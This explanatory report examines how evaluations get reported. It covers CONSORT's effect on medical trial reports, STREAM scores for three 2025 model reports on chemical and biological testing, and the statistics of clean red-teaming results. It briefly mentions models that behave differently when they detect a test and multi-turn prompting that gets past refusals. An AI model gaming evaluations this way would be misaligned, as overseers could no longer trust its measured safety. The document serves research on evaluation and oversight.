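Medicine has better evidence, mainly because its best-known checklist is older and covers a very common kind of study. CONSORT, first published in 1996, lists what researchers should include in a report of a randomised trial, where chance determines each patient's treatment. Earlier research had found that trials with low-quality reports overstate treatment benefits by about 30%.

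Boeije and Willis cite an early test of CONSORT in the article that introduced their own checklist. In *Use of the CONSORT Statement and Quality of Reports of Randomized Trials*, Moher, Jones and Lepage (2001) collected 211 trial reports from the first halves of 1994 and 1998. The *BMJ*, *JAMA* and *The Lancet* had adopted CONSORT between those periods. *The New England Journal of Medicine* had not, so it served as the comparison.

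Two reviewers checked every report against 40 yes-or-no items based on CONSORT. They also judged whether each report made clear how the researchers had concealed the next treatment assignment from the people enrolling patients. A doctor who knows the next assignment can steer particular patients towards or away from a treatment. The reviewers also scored each report out of five on the Jadad scale, which covers randomisation, blinding and dropouts.

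The table gives the averages. Those for 1998 come from adding the published change to the 1994 figure.

| Measure | Adopting journals, 1994 | Adopting journals, 1998 | Comparison journal, 1994 | Comparison journal, 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONSORT items reported, out of 40 | 23.4 | 27.1 | 22.0 | 22.8 |
| Reports unclear about concealment | 61% | 39% | 69% | 61% |
| Jadad score, out of 5 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
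| Reports meeting the title item | 35% | 86% | 12% | 0% |
| Reports meeting the abstract item | 61% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Reports accounting for dropouts | 83% | 84% | 92% | 86% |
| Discussion items reported, out of 3 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.6 |

Reports in the adopting journals improved by 3.7 checklist items, versus 0.8 in the comparison journal. A statistical model that accounted for the individual journals estimated the adopters' extra gain at 3.8 items (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 6.5). The drop in reports that were unclear about concealment is arguably more important, because poor concealment is a known source of bias.

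The gains were uneven, however. The title and abstract items, only 2 of the 40, account for nearly a quarter of the adopters' improvement. They are also among the easiest for an author to fix and an editor to spot. The combined score for the 22 methods items rose by just 1.6, and scores on the discussion items hardly changed. This resembles the pattern in the 2013 trial, in which a checklist led researchers to add facts more readily than explanations.

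By journal, the average report gained 6.4 items in the *BMJ* and 4.9 in *The Lancet*, but only 1.6 in *JAMA*, an increase that could easily be due to chance. *JAMA* had started well ahead, and by 1998 all three journals averaged between 26.7 and 27.6 items. Even in these journals, which had adopted CONSORT, the average report still omitted about a third of the items.

Moher and colleagues claim only an association. They wanted more comparison journals but found only one, which supplied 26 reports in 1994 and 37 in 1998. Anything else that distinguished that journal could explain the gap. The 1998 reports appeared only 12 to 18 months after the other journals endorsed CONSORT, so the study may also have come too early to measure the full effect.

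The scoring deserves some caution. The reviewers could see each report's journal and year, and they worked on behalf of the group that had produced CONSORT. In a trial run on ten reports, they agreed perfectly on several items but only moderately on concealment, with a kappa of 0.53, where 1 means the two raters agreed perfectly and 0 means they agreed no more than expected by chance. Anyone who scores AI model reports against a checklist will face the same difficulty, because deciding whether a description is "clear" takes judgement.

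A later review of such studies by Plint, Moher and colleagues (2006) also found that reports were better in journals that had adopted CONSORT, although Turner, Moher and colleagues (2011), in *The influence of CONSORT on the quality of reporting*, acknowledge that some of the underlying studies used poor methods. Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012), in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, summarise an updated review for Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. The reviewers compared journals that endorsed CONSORT with journals that did not, and the same journals before and after endorsement. They examined 27 outcomes, made up of the 22 items in the 2001 version of CONSORT, four further items on blinding and a total score. *The effect of the CONSORT statement* (2020), in its account of the review, reports that authors' adherence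 still had many flaws.

By then well over 200 journals had endorsed CONSORT, according to *Endorsement of the CONSORT Statement by high impact factor medical journals* (2008). Many authors still left out even the flow diagram, a chart that shows how many patients entered a trial and what became of them. *The effect of the CONSORT statement* cites a count in which 263 of 469 trials (56%) included one in 2009. An editor can spot a missing diagram in seconds, so many journals evidently did not insist on one.

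### Asking for a checklist and enforcing it

The Cochrane reviewers counted a journal as endorsing CONSORT whether it required authors to use it or only recommended it. Their average combines both kinds of journal, so it cannot show how much requiring CONSORT would achieve.

*Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting* separates the two. The researchers recruited journals that mentioned CONSORT in their instructions to authors but did not require a completed checklist. When authors revised their manuscripts, editors asked them to register with an online tool, which randomly assigned them to one of two versions. One version produced a flow diagram and a checklist tailored to the author's type of trial, and the author had to submit both to the editor; the other produced only the diagram. Random assignment makes this a much stronger design than comparing journals, because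 the two groups of authors should differ only by chance. The main measure was the proportion of CONSORT items that each published article reported.

Researchers in animal science tested a checklist requirement more directly. ARRIVE is a checklist for reports of animal experiments, covering details such as how the researchers housed the animals and assigned them to groups. In *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019), a journal required a completed ARRIVE checklist for randomly chosen submissions and handled the others as usual.

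The simplest explanation of the CONSORT findings, which both trials address, is that authors report more once a journal gives them the checklist. This explanation may be wrong, because an author can complete a form by entering a page number beside each item, whether or not the page contains a proper answer. The form that Luckett and colleagues completed shows how easily this could happen, although their own answers are mostly sound.

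Having somebody who compares the form with the manuscript and can refuse to publish until the two match may matter more. That would explain why title items, which an editor can check at a glance, improved so quickly in the adopting journals, and why explanations improved so little. This is an inference, because Moher and colleagues did not measure how closely editors checked. They could not tell whether the gaps that remained in 1998 were the fault of authors, journals or both.

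If the inference is right, it is a problem for AI, because a developer normally publishes its own model report and no editor can send it back. A company could fill in all ten categories and still write "experienced testers" under participant selection and "expert review" under data analysis. An outside evaluator or a regulator could act as the editor, but only with access to the underlying records and some power to delay publication or the model's release. They would do best to start by asking for the reasons for each decision, since authors are least likely to supply those unprompted.

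## Three model reports from 2025 scored on their chemical and biological tests

AI developers have had their own reporting checklist, STREAM, since August 2025. It covers only benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and it lists what a model report should disclose about them. Two months after it appeared, three of its authors used it to score the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

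### What STREAM requires

McCaslin and colleagues built on an earlier checklist by their co-author Luca Righetti of GovAI, a research centre for AI governance. The three lead authors each extended it separately and then merged their versions, and 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies commented on the result. Five people scored two model reports with a late draft to see whether its wording led them to similar verdicts.

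The 28 criteria fall into six groups.

| Group | Criteria | Examples of what a report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat model; which scores would show that the model has or lacks the ability; a sample question |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Number of questions; answer format; who or what graded the answers |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Version tested; safeguards in place; prompts and tools |
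| Model performance | 3 | Scores; uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How people did on the same test, or why there is no such comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion; what would have changed it; how long staff had to consider the results before release |

Each criterion earns one point at the full-credit level, half a point at the minimum level and nothing below that. For the sample question, the minimum is one question with an answer, and the developer may black out dangerous parts. Full credit also requires a statement of whether the question is typical of the test. For uncertainty, the minimum is a confidence interval or a similar measure, and full credit also requires the number of runs. Under this scoring, a report is sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully meets every criterion.

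They also tried to prevent empty answers. They ask for facts, such as what experience the question-writers had in the field and whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key, because evasive answers are then easier to spot. They avoided questions such as whether a report describes how the test was developed, because a developer could satisfy these with a vague sentence. The information must also be in the model report itself, so a developer gets no credit for experts' scores that appear only in a separate paper about the benchmark.

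### What the three reports left out

The three reports came out between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed, so their scores can't show whether the standard improves reports. Reed and colleagues deliberately picked reports that were among the most detailed available, one per company. Some other companies had published no report on their leading models, or too little to score, so a typical report from that spring was probably worse.

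For most of the tests, two analysts applied the criteria independently, noting the relevant passages and a reason for each verdict. All three authors then met to resolve disagreements, by consensus where possible and otherwise by majority vote. They sent their verdicts to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalising the scores. Because of time constraints, only one analyst did the first pass on the Gemini report.

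The procedure was careful, and the authors published their reasons in a supplement. But they had helped write the standard, and the article does not give a figure for how often the two analysts initially agreed. STREAM requires such a figure for full credit when people grade a test.

Reed and colleagues count 23 criteria in STREAM rather than 28, apparently because some are alternatives, such as the three for human graders and the three for automated ones. For each criterion, they took the best score from any test in any report. On that basis, the reports together fully met 8 criteria, partly met another 8, and did not meet the other 7.

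Those totals combine the strengths of three companies. The scores for individual tests are lower.

| Model report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, on correcting faulty laboratory procedures | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Part of LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology troubleshooting | 5 of 19 |
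| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Knowledge related to chemical and biological weapons | 5 of 19 |

For Claude and Gemini, these counts are the highest of any test in the model's report. The totals treat every criterion as equally important, so they are a rough guide at best, but they can show gaps that a broader rating hides. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison by an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, credited the Claude report with a "high level of detail" on chemical and biological testing. That rating also covered red-teaming and a trial with human participants, neither of which STREAM covers. Readers could not have learned from it that the report's best-described benchmark met fewer than half of the criteria.

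Three of the gaps common to all the reports are especially important. First, no report included a sample question. Anthropic's report includes a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons, written by the consultancy Deloitte, but describes the test's subject only in general terms. Readers cannot tell whether the questions require facts or a plan, or whether a brief summary would count as a correct answer. One question with the pathogen's name removed could have made much of this clear. OpenAI had published a redacted question of this kind in 2024.

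The reports also lacked a full account of elicitation. According to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, the company tried custom training, scaffolding (software that helps a model work through a task) and prompting "where relevant", but the section on the virology test does not state which of these it used there. OpenAI warns that its results are a lower bound on what the models can do, but without those details readers cannot judge how much higher their true abilities might be. Of the seven companies covered by the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), only two reported testing a version of the model without its safety mitigations, and neither reported training that version specifically for the subject of the test.

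Finally, no report specified which results would have overturned its conclusion. OpenAI concluded that o3 had not reached its "High" risk level for biology, based on four tests with mixed results. On the virology questions, o3 beat the average human score. On ProtocolQA, it fell short of the experts' consensus score of 54%. On questions about practical know-how, it beat the 80th-percentile score for PhD-level experts (63%) but not their consensus score (80%). OpenAI considered the long-form questions almost too easy to still be informative. The report does not specify whether a pass on ProtocolQA would have been enough to change the risk level. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, but not how the results would combine into a higher or lower level.

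### How the answer format changed the virology result

All three reports include a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, created by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, in which a model has to work out what went wrong in a laboratory experiment. Google gave labelled confidence intervals for its result but no human scores. OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no labelled confidence intervals. Readers need both to judge whether a model has outperformed the experts.

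OpenAI covers the test in two sentences and a chart. It used 350 single-answer multiple-choice questions, and every model beat the average human score of 40%. Reed and colleagues point out that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59%, so readers would likely conclude that o3 was no better than o1 at solving problems in a virology laboratory.

SecureBio recommends a harder format, in which the model has to identify every correct answer to a question. When it later tested both models that way, the newer o3 did better after all, scoring 44% to o1's 35%.

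Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier version may have reached a ceiling, so that it could no longer distinguish the two models. This is plausible because a model can answer a question with only one right answer by comparing the options and choosing the likeliest. When several answers may be right, it has to judge each option, and a single mistake makes the whole answer wrong. Weaknesses that elimination would hide are then more likely to lower the score.

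OpenAI used an early set of questions that differed slightly from the final one, which could account for part of o3's drop from 59% to 44%. This matters less when comparing o3 with o1, because the choice of questions affected both models.

OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and that it expected them to do so soon. A nine-point gain from o1 to o3 supports that forecast, while a tie would count against it. Neither result shows by itself that o3 was dangerous.

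OpenAI did disclose the answer format, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out. But OpenAI did not explain why it chose the easier format or warn that this format might hide progress. It was more helpful about ProtocolQA, explaining that it had turned 108 multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones, which made the test harder and more realistic.

A later report on the same virology test contains much of what was missing in 2025. SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and reported a score of 52.0% (±0.3 points) on 322 questions. SecureBio also reported that it ran the test at least ten times, that the model refused no questions, and that OpenAI had switched off its filter for biological content. It cautioned that human experts often answered only some of the questions in its tests. With these details, a reader can compare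 the score much more safely with o3's 44% than with the 59% in OpenAI's chart.

### STREAM and the ten categories

One of STREAM's criteria is that developers state where they departed from the method a test's designer recommends. That criterion would not have helped in April 2025, because SecureBio had not yet published a recommendation. The ten-category checklist includes a broader question about the basis for each design feature, which would still have applied. To answer it properly, OpenAI would have had to explain why it chose the easier format.

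STREAM is more exact than the *Cognitive Interviewing Reporting Framework (CIRF)* on most other points. The CIRF has a general item on how researchers considered reliability. For a test with human graders, STREAM requires the number of graders per answer, how they settled disagreements and a statistic for their agreement. STREAM also covers details about model versions, safeguards, elicitation and automated graders that the CIRF's ten categories lack.

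The older checklist covers what happened during the work more thoroughly. Researchers who follow it report findings on each survey question, whereas a developer can satisfy STREAM with summary scores and one sample question. Unlike the older checklist, STREAM has no items on protocol changes, saturation or providing the main study documents. None of STREAM's 28 criteria covers ethical approval or consent, although the standard does cover how developers recruited and motivated the people whose scores serve as a comparison.

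These omissions matter little for a benchmark with fixed questions, but they would matter a great deal for red-teaming. Version 1 of STREAM excludes red-teaming and "uplift" studies, which measure how much better people perform a task with AI than without it. McCaslin and colleagues expect many of their criteria to carry over, but they warn that the standard is not sufficient for either method. Reed and colleagues therefore did not score exercises such as Deloitte's expert red-teaming of Claude Opus 4, which was probably the part of Anthropic's biological testing most like a cognitive interview.

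No later version of STREAM appears to have filled this gap, and nobody appears to have published STREAM scores for model reports from 2026. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed and recommended repeating the exercise on newer ones.

Other assessments of later reports use different criteria. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, scored the documentation of 50 models for less than $3 in total. They put Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft at about 80% on a framework with 23 subsections. Anthropic's score is nearly double the one its Claude Opus 4 report received under STREAM, but the two aren't comparable. The framework covers model documentation in general, with safety evaluation making up a quarter of the weight, while STREAM covers how each chemical or biological benchmark is described.

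The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because the company runs a broader range of evaluations. This ranking doesn't measure compliance with STREAM, since a company can run more tests without describing any of them more fully. Reuel and colleagues have applied their Evaluation Cards to 5,816 models, but the cards don't measure compliance with STREAM either.

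### Details that could help an attacker

Developers can object that full disclosure would be dangerous. A sample question about altering a virus might contain useful information, and a complete account of elicitation might show people how to get past a model's safeguards. Developers may also want secrecy because publishing test questions lets future models learn the answers in training, and because elicitation methods may be commercially valuable.

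STREAM's first solution is to remove only the dangerous parts of a test question. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example that asks for a detailed laboratory procedure. They blank out the pathogen, the modification and the steps of the answer, but leave the structure of the task visible and say that the question is about average in difficulty for the test. This shows readers what kind of knowledge the test requires without teaching them how to do anything harmful.

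When even that would reveal too much, the developer can have an independent third party review the details and attest to them. If the model report confirms this, the developer loses no points under STREAM for omitting them. Reed and colleagues applied the same rule to the three reports.

The developer still makes the first decision about what is too sensitive to publish, and STREAM lets it protect proprietary methods as well as dangerous information. A company could use that freedom to keep an embarrassing weakness in its testing out of the public report, so the attestation needs to be specific. "We reviewed the elicitation methods" would be almost useless to a reader. A statement that the reviewers read every prompt, and that the testers spent 200 hours on the work and did not try further training, would be far more useful.

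The danger of disclosure also explains only some of the gaps. Disclosing how many times a developer ran a test would not help anyone make a weapon, and disclosing which combination of results would have led to a higher risk level poses no obvious danger. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may omit that combination because they prefer to weigh the evidence as a whole instead of following a fixed rule. They ask only that a developer register an indicative set of results in advance, which it could revise as it learned more.

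Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, although other researchers had already published experts' scores on the same tests. When Reed and colleagues added those scores to Google's chart, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison probably favors Gemini, because the experts took a harder format of the test than the model did. Still, including the experts' scores would have shown readers that Gemini performed at roughly the level of human experts, without giving an attacker any new information.

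## Red-teaming by people: what reports leave out and what finding nothing shows

STREAM's first version leaves out red-teaming. Two CSET researchers, Ji and Shea-Blymyer, have since interviewed 17 practitioners about what red-teaming reports should contain. They describe the interviews in *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports*, a poster for the 2026 DEF CON hacker conference. The practitioners agreed on four essentials: the threat model, the details of the method, the harms that testers elicited, and information that could help reduce those harms.

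### Four essentials and ten categories

All four fit into the *Cognitive Interviewing Reporting Framework (CIRF)*. The threat model belongs under research objectives and the harms under findings. Details of the method belong under research design, participant selection, data collection and data analysis. Information for repairs belongs under conclusions, where the checklist has an item for a copy of any modified questions.

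Ethics, strengths and limitations, and report format have no counterpart among the four essentials. The practitioners may still care about them, but the absence of limitations is awkward when testers elicit no harms. A report built on the four essentials would then have an empty findings section and nothing to help readers judge how much the lack of findings means.

Published reports of red-teaming have had large gaps for years. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* examined six early exercises, including Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4 and a public event at DEF CON. Only three of the exercises made public any examples of the harmful behaviour that testers had found, and only one of those released a full set of attacks, 38,961 in all. None reported its full cost. Every exercise found problems, but none led the developer to withhold the model. Developers often gave few details of their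 fixes, so outsiders could not tell whether the fixes were adequate.

Testers recruited from the public typically had 30 to 50 minutes for a task, and some kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce. A report on such an exercise could list hundreds of failures and still contain no evidence about harms that take longer to elicit. The survey therefore recommends that reports name any significant risks the team knowingly left untested.

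### How prompts and categories shape what counts as harm

A list of harms also depends on what the team agreed to call a harm. Of the 104 research papers in the same survey, 69 dealt only with risks that people may define differently, such as hate speech. Another 19 dealt only with risks that are, by the survey's definition, unacceptable in any context, such as leaks of private information.

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who build or reuse red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts or conversations meant to make a model misbehave. Ten of the 22 reused existing datasets and largely inherited someone else's definition of harm, but they still made choices of their own. One used mostly prompts about illegal activity because he thought fake news about celebrities was less serious. Another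 removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, a widely used dataset, because he disagreed with the labels. A practitioner who built a dataset about stigma from scratch kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States.

These choices are defensible, but each one changes what a later success rate measures. A model could do very well on the prompts about illegal activity and still write celebrity hoaxes on request.

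Answers were also hard to grade, because a model sometimes refuses and then answers anyway in the same reply, or gives made-up bomb-making instructions. One practitioner working abroad could not decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law there differed from the law at home. Several practitioners used AI graders because they had too many answers to read; one helped run a competition that produced more than 2 million conversations. But another found that an AI grader could score the same prompt differently at different times.

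Published tools give little help with this. CSET examined 23 red-teaming resources, 18 of which could run tests directly. More than half of those 18 included an AI grader, but CSET found no documentation of how reliable the grades were.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues conclude that harmfulness is constructed through such choices and is not something fixed that testers discover. That is convincing for cannabis and celebrity news but less so for a working recipe for poison gas, although one interviewee pointed out that it takes a professional to judge whether such a recipe is accurate. The study is also better evidence about universities than about companies, since 15 of the 22 participants were PhD students and only three of the invited industry practitioners took part.

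A red team can reduce the uncertainty by deciding in advance what counts as a flaw. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* describes the rule used at DEF CON's second public red-teaming challenge. A flaw was behaviour that significantly violated the model card, and participants had to prove that their input was statistically likely to produce it. Readers of the results therefore know what counted as a flaw, and that the exercise could have missed any harm the model card did not cover.

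Nineteen of the 22 practitioners worked only with single prompts, but a model that refuses a blunt request may comply after several exchanges. Finding no failures with single prompts is therefore little evidence of how the model behaves in longer conversations.

### How many tries it takes to see a problem

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues stopped recruiting once they had "reached data saturation", meaning that interviews no longer revealed anything new. Such a statement can be weaker evidence than it sounds, as can a "yes" to the checklist's question about saturation.

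Suppose that a fault in a survey question affects a proportion p of respondents, and that researchers hold n interviews. Each interview misses the fault with probability 1 − p. If the interviews are independent, all of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing it at least once is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a fault affects one respondent in ten, the chance of seeing it at least once in five interviews is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. A team that stopped because five interviews in a row had revealed nothing new would have had a 59% chance of missing such a fault in those five. *Sample size for pre-tests of questionnaires* (Perneger, Courvoisier and colleagues, 2014) recommends 30 interviews as a default, which raises the chance of seeing the fault to 96%.

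For 520 prompts and a failure that occurs once in a thousand prompts, the formula also gives about 41% (1 − 0.999^520). The test is therefore no more likely to reveal that failure than five interviews are to reveal the problem in the earlier example, even though 520 prompts sounds much more thorough.

Both figures assume that somebody notices the fault whenever it occurs. Blair and Conrad (2011), in *Sample Size for Cognitive Interview Pretesting*, drop that assumption, because a respondent can misunderstand a question and still answer it without hesitation. They add a detection probability, d, which makes the formula 1 − (1 − dp)^n, and consider values of d between 0.4 and 0.9. When d is 0.4, five interviews reveal a one-in-ten fault only 18% of the time.

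In AI testing, d is the share of real failures that the grader detects. If the grader misses half of them, the chance of finding a failure that occurs on one prompt in a thousand, using 520 prompts, falls from 41% to 23%.

Evidence from real interviews points the same way. In an earlier conference paper, *The Effect of Sample Size on Cognitive Interview Findings* (2006), researchers conducted 90 cognitive interviews and drew samples of 5 to 50 from them. The small samples missed many problems, some of them quite serious, and even samples of 50 did not reveal every problem.

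The total number of interviews can also mislead. Hamilton, Hoens and colleagues (2018), in *Development and pre-testing of the Patient Engagement In Research Scale (PEIRS)*, used the ten-category checklist as a guide and interviewed 12 people in two rounds, revising the questionnaire after each. The interviewer aimed to probe at least two people's views on each question. Twelve interviews that all covered the same wording would have a 72% chance of revealing a one-in-ten fault. For a question that only two people discussed, the chance would be 19%. Readers can likewise learn little from a red team's total number of attempts unless the report breaks it down by type of harm and version of the model.

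Besides adding interviews, researchers can raise p by choosing people who are likely to have trouble with the questions, as Perneger and colleagues suggest. With ten interviews, raising p from 5% to 15% doubles the chance of seeing the fault, from 40% to 80%. Using skilled attackers in an AI test has much the same effect, because they are more likely to expose a hidden weakness.

### How much a clean result is worth

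In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how far a null result (a test that finds no failure) should change a reader's mind. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company that might benefit from demand for more testing, but the mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and anyone can recompute the figures.

The calculation compares two possibilities. Either the model fails at an elevated rate, p_u, or it fails at a lower rate that the evaluator considers acceptable, p_s. If n prompts are independent, the chance that none produces a failure is (1 − p_u)^n in the first case and (1 − p_s)^n in the second. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio for a clean result:

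Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

A reader updates the odds that the model has the elevated rate by multiplying them by Λ₀. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0.1 divides them by ten. Kaur sets the acceptable rate at half the elevated one because 50% is the reduction that safety reports most often claim.

The table works through two of Kaur's cases. The last row assumes that the reader began by thinking the two rates equally likely.

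| | 458 prompts, 1% or 0.5% | 520 prompts, 0.1% or 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a clean result at the elevated rate | 1.0% | 59.4% |
| Chance of a clean result at the acceptable rate | 10.1% | 77.1% |
| Likelihood ratio, Λ₀ | 0.10 | 0.77 |
| Probability of the elevated rate after a clean result | 9% | 44% |

A clean result is strong evidence against the elevated rate in the first case but very weak evidence in the second, where the result would probably have been clean even if the rate were elevated.

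The number of prompts needed to bring the ratio down to a chosen target, τ, follows from the same formula, where ln is the natural logarithm:

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]

For a target of 0.1, this gives 458 prompts when the elevated rate is 1% and 4,602 when it is 0.1%. The target depends on how bad a wrong decision would be. A regulator who starts with even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs a ratio of 0.01. That takes 915 prompts at the 1% rate and 9,204 at the 0.1% rate.

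Even the strong result only favours a failure rate of 0.5% over one of 1%, and a model that fails once in 200 harmful requests is not obviously safe. A reader who would set a different acceptable rate cannot use the ratio as it stands.

An upper bound avoids that difficulty because it doesn't require choosing an acceptable rate. At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate compatible with n independent trials without a failure is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 520 prompts, that is 0.57%, or about one in 174. The same calculation applies to interviews. According to Perneger and colleagues, after five interviews without a problem, a fault could still affect up to 45% of respondents, and after 30, up to 10%.

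For very rare failures, no practical number of prompts is enough. Kaur assumes that a developer could run at most 100,000 prompts and finds that a clean result could not even halve the odds that a model has the elevated failure rate if that rate were below about one in 72,000. Kaur argues that developers would have to rely on other kinds of evidence for a catastrophic harm that rare, but does not claim that any particular harm is.

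Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. With 520 prompts and an elevated failure rate of 1%, a clean result provides 1.4 times as much evidence. This is correct, but the comparison is about how often the model fails. One failure in 520 would also favour the lower rate, since a model with the higher rate would be expected to fail about five times. If the question is whether the model can produce a harmful answer at all, one reproducible failure is far better evidence than any number of refusals.

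### What counts as one trial

All these figures assume that trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the probabilities for another. Prompts in a dataset often break this assumption. One practitioner told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that many prompts in AdvBench, the 520-prompt benchmark behind Kaur's examples, differ only superficially. A model that refuses one prompt will probably refuse its near-copies too, so testing them adds little information.

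Kaur describes a standard correction, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a family of similar prompts and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts are equivalent to about 153 independent ones, and their chance of revealing a one-in-a-thousand failure falls from 41% to about 14%. The correction is approximate, and the family size and correlation used here are illustrative, not measured from AdvBench.

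Repeated answers to the same prompt cause a similar problem. Kaur cites the example of Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, which describes a test of 328 prompts with five answers to each. The model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of the prompts, or 1.2%. The share of harmful answers also matters because users receive individual answers, but the report does not state how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. In one of the four cases, the attack disrupted only about half of the answers.

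When testers adapt as they go, their prompts are even less like independent trials. Kaur counts an expert's whole campaign as one trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the replies to earlier ones. A new trial requires starting again with a different tester who knows nothing about the first attempt.

By that rule, the 82 attempts in Kim and colleagues' study of university stereotypes count as at most 20 trials, one for each tester. If all 20 testers had failed, the upper bound would have been 14%, meaning that about one in seven similar testers could still succeed within 45 minutes.

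Developers' reports rarely contain enough information for such corrections. In a preliminary review of nine of them, the latest from May 2025, Kaur found only one result with exact figures for both failures and trials. None of the reports described how much the trials depended on one another.

### Why the success rate of attacks is not enough

Kaur explains that a red team's failure is not necessarily strong evidence of safety, even if the team usually succeeds. If a campaign has probability q₁ of succeeding against a dangerous model and q₀ against an acceptable one, its failure multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

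Suppose that q₁, the success rate against dangerous models, stays at 0.9 while q₀ varies. If q₀ is 0.1, one failed campaign divides the odds by nine. If q₀ is 0.85, it reduces them by only a third. If q₀ is also 0.9, it leaves them unchanged, because the attack works equally well on acceptable and dangerous models. Kaur chose these values for illustration, and they do not describe any real red team.

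A developer can estimate q₁ by having its red team attack a model already known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur writes that developers routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their testers succeed against them. Even a published rate could overstate how often testers would succeed against the model under test, if that model behaves differently in response to signs of a test. The other rate, q₀, is harder to estimate because it requires a model already known to be acceptable.

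Red-teaming results also depend on the testers' tools and instructions. CSET compares red-teaming to hiring people to break into a bank vault. If they fail, that is evidence of good security, but a team equipped with lockpicks has not tested whether someone could persuade an employee to open the door. Feffer and colleagues make a similar point about instructions. An exercise that finds few harms of some kind provides evidence about its instructions as well as the model, and it cannot certify the absence of harms that testers were never told to look for.

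Success rates are also a poor way to compare two models when failures are rare. Kaur calculates that a developer would need about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 23%. A report that a new model is "no worse" than the old one may therefore mean only that the test was too small to find a difference.

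### What a null result needs beside it

Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 fields and writes that developers already hold all the necessary data. That seems optimistic, since the fields include q₀, which Kaur elsewhere admits is hard to estimate. The template also has no field for the rules testers used to decide when to stop and how to grade answers. The ten-category checklist comes closer to covering both, since it includes questions about saturation and about how researchers identified problems from the raw data.

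At a minimum, a report should give the number of trials, what counted as a trial, and what the trials had in common, such as shared templates or testers who exchanged ideas. It should also give the grading rule and the share of known failures that the grader caught, because a harmful answer that nobody recognised looks the same as a safe one.

The stopping rule matters most when developers repair a model and test it again. Suppose a model fails on one prompt in a thousand and the developer's repairs do nothing. A run of 520 independent prompts will still produce no failures 59% of the time. If the developer makes up to three runs, the chance that at least one has no failures rises to 93%. A report that describes only that run would make useless repairs look successful. Survey testers face the same risk, since they too revise and retest until no new problems appear. Perneger and colleagues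 advise testing another fairly large sample, such as 30 people, after each correction.

Finally, the report should state the failure rate that the test could have detected, and with what probability. An invented report on a search for help with making a nerve agent might read:

> Thirty chemists each had one two-hour session with the same version of the model and did not share their results. We fixed the number of sessions in advance, and this was the only round of testing. Two other chemists read every conversation and counted any workable step towards the agent as a failure. In a trial on 40 conversations with known failures, they caught all 40. They found no failures in the 30 test sessions. If one in ten such sessions produced a failure, 30 sessions would have a 96% chance of including at least one.

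Thirty clean sessions give an upper bound of about 10%. If each chemist had sent 40 prompts, the developer might be tempted to count 1,200 trials and report an upper bound of 0.25% from the same conversations.

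## When the evaluator is the developer: two surveys of published reports

Willis's examples showed that survey offices also test their own questionnaires, so self-testing alone cannot be the problem. Survey offices differ from AI developers in what they need the test for.

### Testing to repair and testing to reassure

A survey office conducts cognitive interviews mainly to fix its questions. When a respondent cannot tell who counts as a doctor, the interview has succeeded, because the office can reword the question before thousands of people answer it. Rewording takes little effort, and few outsiders will ever base a decision on the interview report.

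A developer's pre-release tests also lead to repairs, and its red-teamers may be just as pleased to find a fault. But the company also publishes the results to assure customers, regulators and the public that the model is safe enough to release. A fault makes that assurance harder to give, and it can mean weeks of retraining, a missed launch date or an awkward paragraph in the model report.

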